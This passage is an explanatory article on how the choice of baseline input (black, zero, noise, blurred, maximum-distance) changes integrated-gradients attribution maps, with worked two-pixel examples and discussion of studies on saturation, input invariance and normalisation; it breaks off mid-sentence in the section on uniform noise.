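# How the choice of baseline input changes attribution maps

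## What is a baseline input, and why do attribution methods need one?

An attribution map gives each feature of a model's input a number showing how much that feature raised or lowered the model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, so the numbers form a second image that can be laid over the original. The output, called the score below, is usually a single value, such as the probability that the model assigns to the class "goldfinch" or the logit behind it (the raw value that the model converts into a probability in its last step).

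People use attribution maps to check what a model relies on. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) drew maps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the maps highlighted a few pixels that looked like lesions. They also found that a second network, which sorts questions by the type of answer they need, wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) lists their method, integrated gradients, as a widely used way to attribute the predictions of language models.

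Integrated gradients compares the input with a second input, the baseline, which represents the absence of content. For photographs, the usual baseline is an all-black image. The user has to choose the baseline, and a different choice generally produces a different attribution map.

### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

The simplest way to score a feature is to change it slightly, hold everything else fixed, and measure how fast the model's output changes. This rate is the gradient, and computing it requires no second input. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to a feature is its coefficient, and practitioners have long multiplied coefficients by feature values to see what drove a prediction. Multiplying a neural network's gradients by its feature values seems like a reasonable extension.

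It fails because of saturation: the score of a network often climbs as a feature appears and then levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a model has a single feature, x, and its score f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. If the input is x = 2 and the baseline is x = 0, the score is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and x must account for the whole difference. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and the attribution is still 0 after multiplying the gradient by the feature value. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require what they call sensitivity, meaning that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.

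Removing features one at a time can also fail. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output increases with the sum of its two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs equal 1, both gradients are 0. Setting either input to 0 reduces the sum to 1 but does not change the output, so this method also assigns no importance to either input. The output changes only when both inputs are lowered enough to bring their sum below 1.

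Large image classifiers saturate in much the same way. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) faded in 2,500 photographs from a blank baseline and recorded how far into the fade the logit reached 90% of its total rise. The average was 28% for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19, all of which are old networks. The logit barely changes for most of the fade, particularly at the finished photograph.

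### What it means for a feature to be missing

The remedy is to look at the score over a range of inputs, from one where the features are absent to the one under study. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this starting point by how people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, liken attribution to the speed of a car, which has meaning only relative to something else (by default, the road).

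A short proof in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) also shows that attribution methods cannot drop the baseline and divide up the score itself. The proof requires the attributions to add up to the score and a feature with no influence on the model to get 0. If a model outputs 5 for every input, no feature has any influence, so every attribution is 0 and the total is 0, not 5. The contradiction disappears if the attributions only have to add up to the *difference* between the scores at the input and at a baseline, because that difference is 5 − 5 = 0.

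A baseline has to represent absence, which is hard to define for a neural network. Integrated gradients comes from cooperative game theory, where a player is either in a coalition or out of it, and one can calculate what the coalition earns in each case. Most models can't leave a feature out this way, because every input slot must hold a number, and any number may carry meaning. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its features. Zero is the usual stand-in for "no information", but the model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A baseline of zeros therefore describes a patient in mortal danger instead of one whose blood sugar wasn't measured.

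### Integrated gradients

Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline and f for the score. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) blends the baseline x′ with the input x. It equals the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1, and values of α in between give points on the straight line joining them. With a black baseline, the blends are the same photograph at every brightness from black to full.

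The term ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to feature i at the blend, and the integral averages that gradient over the whole line. This average deals with saturation because it includes gradients from the part of the line where the score was still rising.

The term in front, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), is the difference factor: how far the feature had to travel from its baseline value. It converts an average rate of change into an amount of change. (It also means that a feature equal to its baseline value gets exactly 0, whatever the gradients are.)

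In the one-input example, the difference factor is 2 − 0 = 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line, where x is below 1, and 0 over the second half, so its average is 1/2. The attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the full rise in the score.

That the two numbers agree is no accident. Integrated gradients satisfies a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

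The attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a short argument for this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. As α grows from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x, and the score goes from f(x′) to f(x). Over each tiny step, the score changes by the sum, across features, of the feature's gradient times the distance it moved, and feature i moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Adding up all the steps gives f(x) − f(x′), and grouping that total by feature gives the attributions. The argument holds for any baseline x′, as long as f is differentiable almost everywhere, as ordinary networks are.

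Completeness therefore holds for every baseline, so it cannot distinguish a good baseline from a bad one. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ and the input (1, 1), where the score is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second differs between the baseline and the input. The score is 0 at both baselines and both sets of attributions add up to 1, so both satisfy completeness even though only the first set gives x₁ any credit.

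Even with the baseline fixed, completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. Miglani and colleagues split the path from baseline to input at the point where the logit had made 90% of its rise, and computed attributions for each part separately. The second part's attributions sum to only the last 10% of the rise, but on Inception-v3 the attribution vector for that part was on average about 2.5 times as long as the one for the first part, because large positive and negative values cancelled in the sum. The full map also resembled the map from the flat second part (cosine similarity 0.88, where 1 means the same direction) more than the map from the steep first part (0.63). Integrated gradients captures the rise that the plain gradient misses, but gradients from the flat part can still dominate the map.

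Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network, so software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced blends:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Each step requires one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because its output was so nonlinear. The procedure has changed little since. For example, *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) traces visual concepts back to pixels using integrated gradients with a black baseline and 50 to 300 steps.

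Completeness can be used to check whether m is large enough. One adds up the attributions, compares the total with f(x) − f(x′), and increases m if the gap is large. In the one-input example, where the right answer is 1, a single step uses only the input itself and gives 0, five steps give 0.8, and 25 steps give 0.96. A small gap means that the sum has enough steps, but it is not evidence that the baseline was sensible.

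### Two other methods that compare with absence

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also explains the difference between the network's score on the real input and its score on a chosen input. They call the chosen input the reference and describe it as a default or "neutral" input suited to the problem. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation on the real input with its activation on the reference, then passes those differences back to the features in a single backward pass. Its contributions also add up to the difference between the two scores.

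Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. That probability dropped sharply when the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, and if a ball in the same photograph stayed visible, "tennis ball" became the top prediction. The grey fill value serves as the baseline for each patch the square covers.

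### What counts as a good baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed two criteria for a baseline. The first is that its score should be close to zero. If f(x′) is about 0, completeness means that the attributions add up to about f(x), so one can read the map as dividing the score among the input's features, without mentioning the baseline. They report that the black image meets this condition for image models.

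A network produces an output even for a black image, so that output is worth checking for each model. Cui and Fan gave a black image to DETR, a model that finds objects and draws boxes around them, and it still produced boxes and class scores. They keep the black image as their baseline anyway and treat the model's output on it as the zero point for the explanation. This is consistent with completeness, but the attributions then account for the difference between the score on the input and the score on the black image, rather than the input's score itself.

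The second criterion is that the baseline should convey a complete absence of signal, so that whatever appears in the map comes from the input alone. A near-zero score does not ensure this, because of adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, carefully designed changes that produce a wrong output. For example, someone could alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. The altered image would meet the first criterion as a baseline for explaining a photograph of an elephant, but it would still contain a microscope and a hidden pattern, and traces of both could appear in the map as though they came from the elephant photograph.

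The first criterion can be checked by running the model once on the baseline. The second is a judgement, and Sundararajan and colleagues offer no way to measure it. They accept both a black image and an image of random noise, and say they prefer black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges, which is a reason based on appearance. For text, they recommend setting every word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) to zero. No real word has that embedding, so a person cannot recognise it as blank text the way they would recognise a blank picture. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the choice mathematically, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings and that an all-zero embedding is the smallest possible.

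Black and noise thus both qualify, but they produce different maps. This is almost inevitable under the formula, because changing x′ changes the difference factor at nearly every pixel and every blend at which the gradient is taken. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem in medical imaging. It defines "basic missingness" as a near-zero class score, which all-zero, blurred and noise baselines are all meant to achieve. On a recording of abnormal pressure in the oesophagus, the maps from all three baselines assigned credit outside the region that mattered. The paper concludes that medicine needs a stricter definition of absence, under which the baseline must also be a plausible picture of a healthy patient and stay close to the original.

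Sarpong and Commey are less concerned. They see a baseline as a modelling choice, with different baselines answering different questions, and they fault researchers who do not report their baseline or who present the result as the only possible map. That seems right as far as it goes, and it fits the x₁ × x₂ example, where each answer is correct relative to its own baseline. But someone with two maps of the same photograph, one computed with a black baseline and one with a noise baseline, usually wants to know only what the model relied on. Both baselines can meet both criteria, and the criteria then give no reason to prefer either map.

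## Why do pixels that match the baseline get no credit?

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). This difference is 0 when the two values are equal, so with a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of 0.

Pixels that nearly match the baseline also lose credit. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the baseline is black. A pixel with a brightness of 10 differs from the baseline by 10, while a white pixel differs by 255, so the darker pixel needs an average gradient 25.5 times as large to get the same attribution. In a colour image, the rule applies separately to the red, green and blue values, so a pure red pixel gets credit only through its red value.

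These zeros come from the definition of the method, so taking more steps in the sum does not remove them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that integrated gradients is the only method that meets certain sets of requirements. One of those requirements is that a feature equal to its baseline value gets 0. They justify it as a limit. If the gradient for a feature always lies between c and d, its attribution lies between c times the difference factor and d times the difference factor, and both products shrink to 0 as the feature approaches its baseline value.

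### A worked example with two pixels

Consider a model that looks at two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its score is

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, so the score measures how much brighter the second pixel is than the first. The input shows a dark object (x₁ = 0) in front of a bright background (x₂ = 1), so the score is 1. Both pixels matter equally, because either brightening the object to 1 or darkening the background to 0 would reduce the score to 0.

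The two pixels are equal in a uniform black (0, 0), white (1, 1) or mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) baseline, so the score is exactly 0. All three baselines therefore pass the near-zero test that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. They also seem to meet the requirement that a baseline contain no signal, since a contrast detector has nothing to detect in an image without contrast.

On the straight line from any of these baselines to the input, x₂ is larger than x₁ everywhere after the starting point. The score there is simply x₂ − x₁, so the gradient is −1 for x₁ and +1 for x₂ along the whole line. Multiplying by the difference factors gives the attributions:

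| Baseline | Score at baseline | Dark object, x₁ | Bright background, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 | (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 | (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 |

Each row adds up to 1, as completeness requires. Someone who saw only the map with the black baseline would conclude that the model uses only the background, while someone who saw only the map with the white baseline would conclude that it uses only the object. The gradients are the same in all three rows, so the maps differ only because of the difference factor. A uniform baseline of brightness c gives the attributions (c, 1 − c), so the user can get any split between the two pixels by choosing a shade of grey.

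A mid-grey baseline gives the intuitively fair answer here only because both pixels are equally far from it. If the object were mid-grey, making the input (0.5, 1), the same baseline would give the object an attribution of 0 and the background 0.5.

### Black whales, dark lesions and a blood sugar of 0

The same pattern appears in photographs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows maps for Inception V4, an image classifier. The map for a killer whale does not highlight the black parts of the animal, while the map for a goldfinch highlights the green background. An interactive figure lets the reader pick a colour from a picture and use it as the baseline. Pixels of that colour then drop out of the map, even if they are part of the main object. Changing the baseline colour therefore only changes which pixels are left out. A white baseline could highlight the whale's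 black skin, but its white patches would disappear from the map.

The map shows 0 on the black skin whether or not the network relied on it. These pictures do not prove that the network did, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) reports the same failure for DenseNet121, another image classifier. With a baseline of zeros, most of its example maps miss dark objects. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds that with the alternatives to an all-zero baseline, regions that resemble the baseline still do not get proper credit. Baselines that vary from pixel to pixel avoid a blind spot for one particular colour, but they bring assumptions of their own. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "often pathological" because it mixes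 up being important to the model with being different from zero. It is still common, though. *OPTIMUS-Prime* uses a black baseline, so its maps cannot give credit to black pixels.

The same problem occurs outside images, as in the medical model from the previous section, which has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a patient has a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal, and the model predicts a high risk. If a doctor runs integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros to find out why, blood sugar will get an attribution of exactly 0.

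Skin cancer gives a more realistic example. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell melanoma from two other kinds of skin lesion. They used two kinds of random noise as baselines instead of black, because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma and a black baseline would resemble the pixels that doctors care about. They argued this from the formula and did not show maps for a black baseline. Their claim that the lesion would get zero importance is slightly overstated, because a dark brown pixel is not black and its attribution would be small rather than zero. But a small attribution is still a serious problem if the surrounding skin is bright and gets a large difference factor.

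Guaranteed zeros can also mislead people who test attribution methods. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether its attribution maps changed. They used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in white on black. For integrated gradients with a black baseline, the rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed close to 1, meaning that the pixels kept nearly the same order. This seemed to show that the maps depended little on what the network had learned.

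In *A Note About*, a reply to this result, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced much of the agreement to the baseline. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, like the baseline, so they get an attribution of exactly 0 from any network, trained or random. Shared zeros raise a rank correlation quickly. For two random lists of positive numbers, it exceeds 0.8 once the same half of the entries is 0 in both. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, and levelled off at about 0.4.

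Even the remaining correlation of 0.4 comes from the difference factor. Both maps are gradients multiplied by the same image, and the comparison used absolute values, so brighter pixels tended to rank higher in both. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by pairs of unrelated random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation dropped to 0. Their results cover only MNIST, which has far more black pixels than most photographs, but they show how much of a map the baseline can determine independently of the network.

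### When it is right to ignore the baseline colour

One can reply that a baseline represents absence, so a feature at its baseline value is absent and a map shouldn't highlight it as important. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* accepts this as central to the definition of a baseline, despite the whale example. The reply works fairly well for MNIST, where a black pixel is a spot without ink. Most people would not want a map to credit the empty corners of the picture.

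The reply works only if the baseline value means "nothing there" wherever it occurs. In a photograph, black can be an unlit corner or the skin of a whale. The two-pixel detector has the same ambiguity, because its object pixel is dark rather than missing, and brightening that pixel would lower the score. Even for digits the reply is incomplete. A 3 differs from an 8 partly in having gaps on its left side, and a map with a black baseline gives those gaps 0 even if the classifier uses them.

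Whether a blood sugar value of 0 should get no credit depends on how the hospital keeps its records. If staff enter 0 when nobody took a measurement, 0 means "missing" and an attribution of 0 is reasonable. But if 0 is a measured value, an attribution of 0 hides a life-threatening reading. The formula treats both cases the same because it receives only the number.

The reply fails most clearly when the sign of a disease is something missing. Geiger and colleagues discuss pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where a healthy swallow produces a wave of pressure and one abnormality is the absence of that wave. Low values therefore indicate disease, so a baseline of zeros is closer to a diseased recording than a healthy one, and the difference factor is close to zero where it should be largest. Chest X-rays of a collapsed lung can raise a similar problem, because the sign of the condition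 may be a missing lung boundary.

Giving these pixels no credit is always correct in a narrower sense, because integrated gradients explains how the score changes between the baseline and the input, and a pixel that did not change contributed nothing to that change. But an attribution of 0 does not show that the model ignores the pixel. The zero can come from the difference factor or from the average gradient, and only a zero gradient along the whole line suggests that the pixel had no influence there. Looking at the average gradient separately helps to distinguish these cases. In the two-pixel example with a black baseline, the dark pixel's attribution is 0, but its average gradient is −1, as large in magnitude as the other pixel's.

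### Why zeros do not always mean black

The black baseline, which many people describe as a vector of zeros, is all zeros only if the network receives black as 0. That depends on how the software encodes images. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, used this fact to challenge several attribution methods.

They trained a small network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and it reached an accuracy of 98.3%. They then constructed a second network that expects the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0. This required no further training. Each unit in the first layer of a network computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. Suppose that one adds a fixed image m to every input and also changes the bias to b − w·m. The unit then computes

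w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

which is the same number as before. In this experiment, m is −1 at every pixel. All later layers receive the same numbers in both networks, so the predictions are identical, and so are the gradients with respect to the pixels.

Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attribution maps should be identical too, because the shift makes no difference to the model. They call this requirement input invariance, and the plain gradient meets it. Integrated gradients met it with a baseline filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, which is 0 for the original network and −1 for the shifted one. With a baseline of zeros for both networks, the maps differed.

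This happens because zero represents black in the original network's inputs and white in the shifted network's, so the experiment compared a black baseline with a white one. The two-pixel detector behaves the same way. Subtracting 1 from each pixel turns its input (0, 1) into (−1, 0) but leaves its score unchanged, because the score depends only on the difference between the pixels. A baseline of zeros now gives attributions of (1, 0), the same result as the white baseline in the table above.

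Kindermans and colleagues also tried shifts that vary from pixel to pixel. They added a checkerboard to every digit and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The checkerboard then appeared in the integrated gradients maps, even with the lowest-value baseline. That baseline has the same value at every pixel, so subtracting it from the shifted input leaves the checkerboard in the difference factor.

The last experiment used a hand-drawn cat and a shift calculated to make the cat appear in the attribution map of a particular digit. If g is the gradient at the digit x and s is the desired map, the shift m = s/g − x makes (x + m) × g equal to s at every pixel. Limiting the shift to 0.3 in either direction kept the digit visible. The formula is designed for the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input, but the cat also appeared in the integrated gradients maps, with both the zero and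 the lowest-value baseline. The network's predictions did not change.

### Moving the baseline with the data

All of these discrepancies disappear if the baseline moves with the data. Let f be the original network and f₂ the shifted one, so that f₂(z) = f(z − m). The input to the shifted network is x + m. Instead of keeping the old numbers for its baseline, use x′ + m, which is the same picture as x′ in the new encoding. The difference factor is then

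(xᵢ + mᵢ) − (x′ᵢ + mᵢ) = xᵢ − x′ᵢ

as it was originally. Every blend between the baseline and the input is the original blend plus m:

(x′ + m) + α[(x + m) − (x′ + m)] = x′ + α(x − x′) + m

Because f₂ first removes m, its gradient at this point equals the gradient of f at the original blend. Both parts of the formula are unchanged, so the attribution map is too. This holds for any fixed image m, including the checkerboard and the cat. The lowest-value baseline passed the first test because subtracting 1 from every pixel also lowers the minimum by 1, so the baseline moved with the data. With the checkerboard shift, the correct baseline is a black image plus a checkerboard, which no single pixel value can produce.

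A feature's attribution should not depend on its units. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that takes temperature as an input, in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. Going from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the difference between the input and the baseline by 1.8 and divides the gradient by 1.8, so the attribution stays the same, provided that a baseline of 0 °C becomes 32 °F. Leaving the baseline at 0 would make it a colder baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property affine scale invariance, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use it as one of the requirements that single out integrated gradients.

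Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the shift test and confirmed part of this. After a uniform shift of 0.5, moving the zero baseline by the same amount restored the original map. Tan also reports that moving the baseline did not restore the map after a cross-shaped shift, and concludes that a network with such a shift is effectively a new model. This conflicts with the derivation above, which holds for a shift of any shape. If the biases cancel the cross and the baseline includes it, the two maps must agree apart from rounding errors. The test most likely applied the shift inconsistently to the biases, the input and the baseline.

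The cat example is therefore weaker evidence against integrated gradients than it appears. The maps changed because the baseline had become a different picture, not because the method reacted to a harmless change of encoding. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods they tested, but they object that this is a case-by-case solution. The criticism does hold for multiplying the gradient by the input, because that method has no baseline for the user to adjust. It also holds for fixed recipes such as "use zeros" or "use the lowest value", because under an unusual encoding either one can correspond to a patterned picture. A person would notice a cat in the map of a handwritten digit, but as Kindermans and colleagues point out, an equivalent distortion in a model for audio or text would be much harder to spot.

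Converting the baseline to a new encoding is not enough to preserve the attributions if the encoding does more than shift and rescale each feature. In the previous section's model, f = x₁ × x₂, each feature gets 1/2 for the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). If the software instead stores the square root of the first feature, u = √x₁, and the model squares it, then f = u² × x₂. The input, baseline and predictions have the same values as before, but the first feature now gets 2/3 and the second gets 1/3. A straight line in the new encoding is a curve in the old one, so the method averages gradients over different blends of the baseline and the input. The complaint that attributions depend on the encoding is justified in this case, and changing the baseline's units cannot fix the problem.

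### What zero means after subtracting the mean

Shifted encodings are common in ordinary image classifiers. A typical program takes each pixel value p, subtracts the mean μ of the training data and divides by the standard deviation σ:

z = (p − μ)/σ

Normalisation turns a pixel value p into (p − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for its colour channel. A vector of zeros therefore represents a flat picture in the average colour, and black becomes −μ/σ. If the program subtracts a separate mean for every pixel position, a vector of zeros represents the average training image.

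In Tan's experiments on MNIST, for example, pixel values run from −0.42 for black to 2.82 for white. Zero is a dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white, so Tan lists "zero" and "black" as separate baselines. With the zero baseline, the empty background of a digit has a difference factor of −0.42 and can receive credit. Only dark grey pixels are guaranteed to get none. For the two-pixel detector, a baseline of this shade would give the object 0.13 and the background 0.87.

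Papers do not always distinguish a black image from a vector of zeros. Goh and colleagues describe their zero baseline as a black image, but also mention that they normalise their inputs. The baseline is black only if the zeros go in before the normalisation. Margeloiu and colleagues normalise their skin images with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so their objection to a black baseline applies to an image that is actually black. A vector of zeros fed straight into their network would have been a flat image in ImageNet's average colour, and different pixels would have lost credit. To avoid the confusion, one can create the baseline as an ordinary image, look at it, and then preprocess it in the same way as the photograph.

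## What do maximum-distance, blurred, uniform and Gaussian baselines assume?

A baseline of one colour assigns zero attribution to pixels of that colour. One remedy is a baseline that varies from pixel to pixel, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares four of them. The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel as far as possible from its value in the photograph. The blurred baseline is an out-of-focus copy of the photograph, the uniform baseline is random noise, and the Gaussian baseline is the photograph with random noise added.

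The article uses Inception V4, the classifier from the killer whale example, and shows maps for four photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which the network classifies correctly and with high confidence. Each map uses 500 steps, and sliders let the reader change the width of the blur and the strength of the Gaussian noise. For each pixel, the map shows the absolute value of the summed red, green and blue attributions, capped at the 99th percentile. A pixel that lowers the score therefore looks the same as one that raises it by the same amount. The article warns that four photographs are too few to judge a baseline by eye, so the comparison is more useful for seeing how each baseline works than for choosing the best one.

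In the calculations below, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

### Maximum distance

The maximum-distance baseline is the valid image with the largest total pixel difference from the input. It sets each pixel to 1 if the input value is below 0.5 and to 0 if it is above, so a pixel of 0.2 gets a baseline value of 1, a difference of 0.8. Every pixel differs from its baseline by at least 0.5, the difference for exact mid-grey, so no pixel's attribution is forced to zero by its colour. The whale's black skin gets the largest possible difference.

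For the contrast detector, which scores how much brighter the second pixel is than the first, the input (0, 1) has the baseline (1, 0). Both pixels pass through 0.5 halfway along the line. Before that point the first pixel is brighter, so the score and both gradients are 0. After it, the gradients are −1 and +1. Averaged over the whole line, they are −0.5 and +0.5, which gives

x₁: (0 − 1) × (−0.5) = 0.5

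x₂: (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5

This is the same even split that a mid-grey baseline gave. The two agree because the straight line from the negative of a pure black-and-white picture to the picture itself always passes through uniform mid-grey halfway along. The second half of the line is therefore the whole path from a mid-grey baseline, and in this example the first half adds nothing.

The drawback of the maximum-distance baseline is that it still shows the content of the image, because it is a negative of the photograph with only two brightness levels per colour channel. A white 3 on a black background becomes a black 3 on a white background, which is still readable. Tan points out that the outlines of objects remain visible and argues that a baseline should not depend on the input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also concedes that the negative doesn't really represent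 missing information. The model's score on the negative also need not be close to zero.

The maximum-distance baseline can also contain edges that the photograph lacks. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in a smooth sky have the values 0.49 and 0.51. Their baseline values are 1 and 0, which creates a sharp edge between them. Halfway along the path from the baseline to the photograph, the pixels are at 0.745 and 0.255, so they differ by 0.49, compared with 0.02 in the photograph. The gradients along the path therefore partly reflect how the network responds to an edge that isn't in the sky.

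*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) studies tabular data instead of images, and points out that the maximum-distance baseline may be an outlier in such data. In a medical record, this baseline would set every measurement to the extreme farthest from the patient's own value, which may produce a combination that no patient has.

### Blur

The blurred baseline borrows an idea from *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017). Fong and Vedaldi were looking for the smallest region of a photograph whose deletion makes the score drop sharply, so they had to choose what to replace it with. They considered a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy, and wanted a change that could plausibly happen to a real photograph. Constant colours and noise created artefacts more easily than blur because they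 introduce sharp contrasts. In one example with a constant colour, the search produced unnatural shapes in the sky when it should have deleted a pole. They used blur for most of their results.

A blurred baseline represents absence as a loss of detail. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and the width of the blur, σ, sets how far the average extends. The table shows the effect on a single row of six pixels, using unweighted averages and repeating the outermost value where the average runs past the end of the row.

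| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-pixel average | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Input minus three-pixel average | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Five-pixel average | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Input minus five-pixel average | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average of the whole row | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
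| Input minus average of the whole row | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the three-pixel average, only the two pixels at the edge differ from the baseline, so the other four get no credit. Blur therefore removes the blind spot for one colour but creates one for smooth areas of any colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes this as a bias towards high-frequency information. Blur may not improve the killer whale's attribution map much. A Gaussian blur with σ = 20 pixels puts about 99% of its weight within 60 pixels, so the centre of a black patch 120 pixels across stays almost black and gets almost no credit, while the whale's outline gets plenty.

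A wider blur spreads the credit further from the edge, but also brings the baseline closer to a flat picture in the photograph's average colour. Once the baseline is flat, it behaves like any other constant baseline, and pixels of the average colour receive no credit. Haug and colleagues likewise found that their blurred and constant baselines performed almost identically on tabular data.

A narrow blur has the opposite problem, because the model may still recognise the object in the baseline. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) introduces Blur IG, a variant of integrated gradients that gradually sharpens the photograph instead of fading it in. The paper recommends starting from a blur strong enough to leave no information. The strength needed depends on the picture, since faint details disappear at a smaller blur width (σ) than high-contrast ones. It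 also depends on the class. In the paper's examples, most of the evidence for a Maltese dog appeared as σ fell from 3 to 0, while most of the evidence for a steel arch bridge appeared between 6 and 3. So a baseline with σ = 3 would hide most of what the network uses to identify the dog's breed but leave most of what it uses to identify the bridge.

Researchers choose quite different blur widths. Fong and Vedaldi used a maximum of 10 pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 20 in its tests and called its settings somewhat arbitrary. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) ran Blur IG with a maximum of 10 because the software's default of 50 did worse on every measure it reported. That result is some evidence against the advice to blur until nothing is left, but it may not carry over to ordinary integrated gradients, which follows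 a different path from Blur IG.

### Uniform noise

The uniform baseline sets every pixel to a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. It assumes that nothing is known about a missing pixel except its range. It doesn't single out one colour, and it doesn't depend on the photograph, so it has no built-in bias towards edges.

But integrated gradients needs an actual image as its baseline, and a single draw is one particular image of random noise. Where the noise happens to match the photograph, the pixel gets little or no attribution. A pixel of 0.4 has a 10% chance of a baseline value within 0.05 of its own. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, that would affect about 5,000 pixels, scattered at random. (In a colour image, all three channels match this closely in only about one pixel in 1,000, but a match in one channel still makes a pixel dimmer in the map.) A neighbouring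 pixel may differ from its baseline value by 0.5 or more, so the map looks speckled even where the gradients are smooth.

Goh and colleagues measured how much neighbouring pixels differ in attribution maps of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On DenseNet121, their roughness index was 1.52 with a baseline of zeros and 1.62 with one draw of uniform noise. On ResNet152, it was 1.51 and 1.54. The increase is small, probably because maps with a constant baseline are already noisy. Averaging maps over several draws makes the increase smaller.

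Uniform noise is not completely neutral about colour either. The average distance between a pixel value x and a random baseline value is

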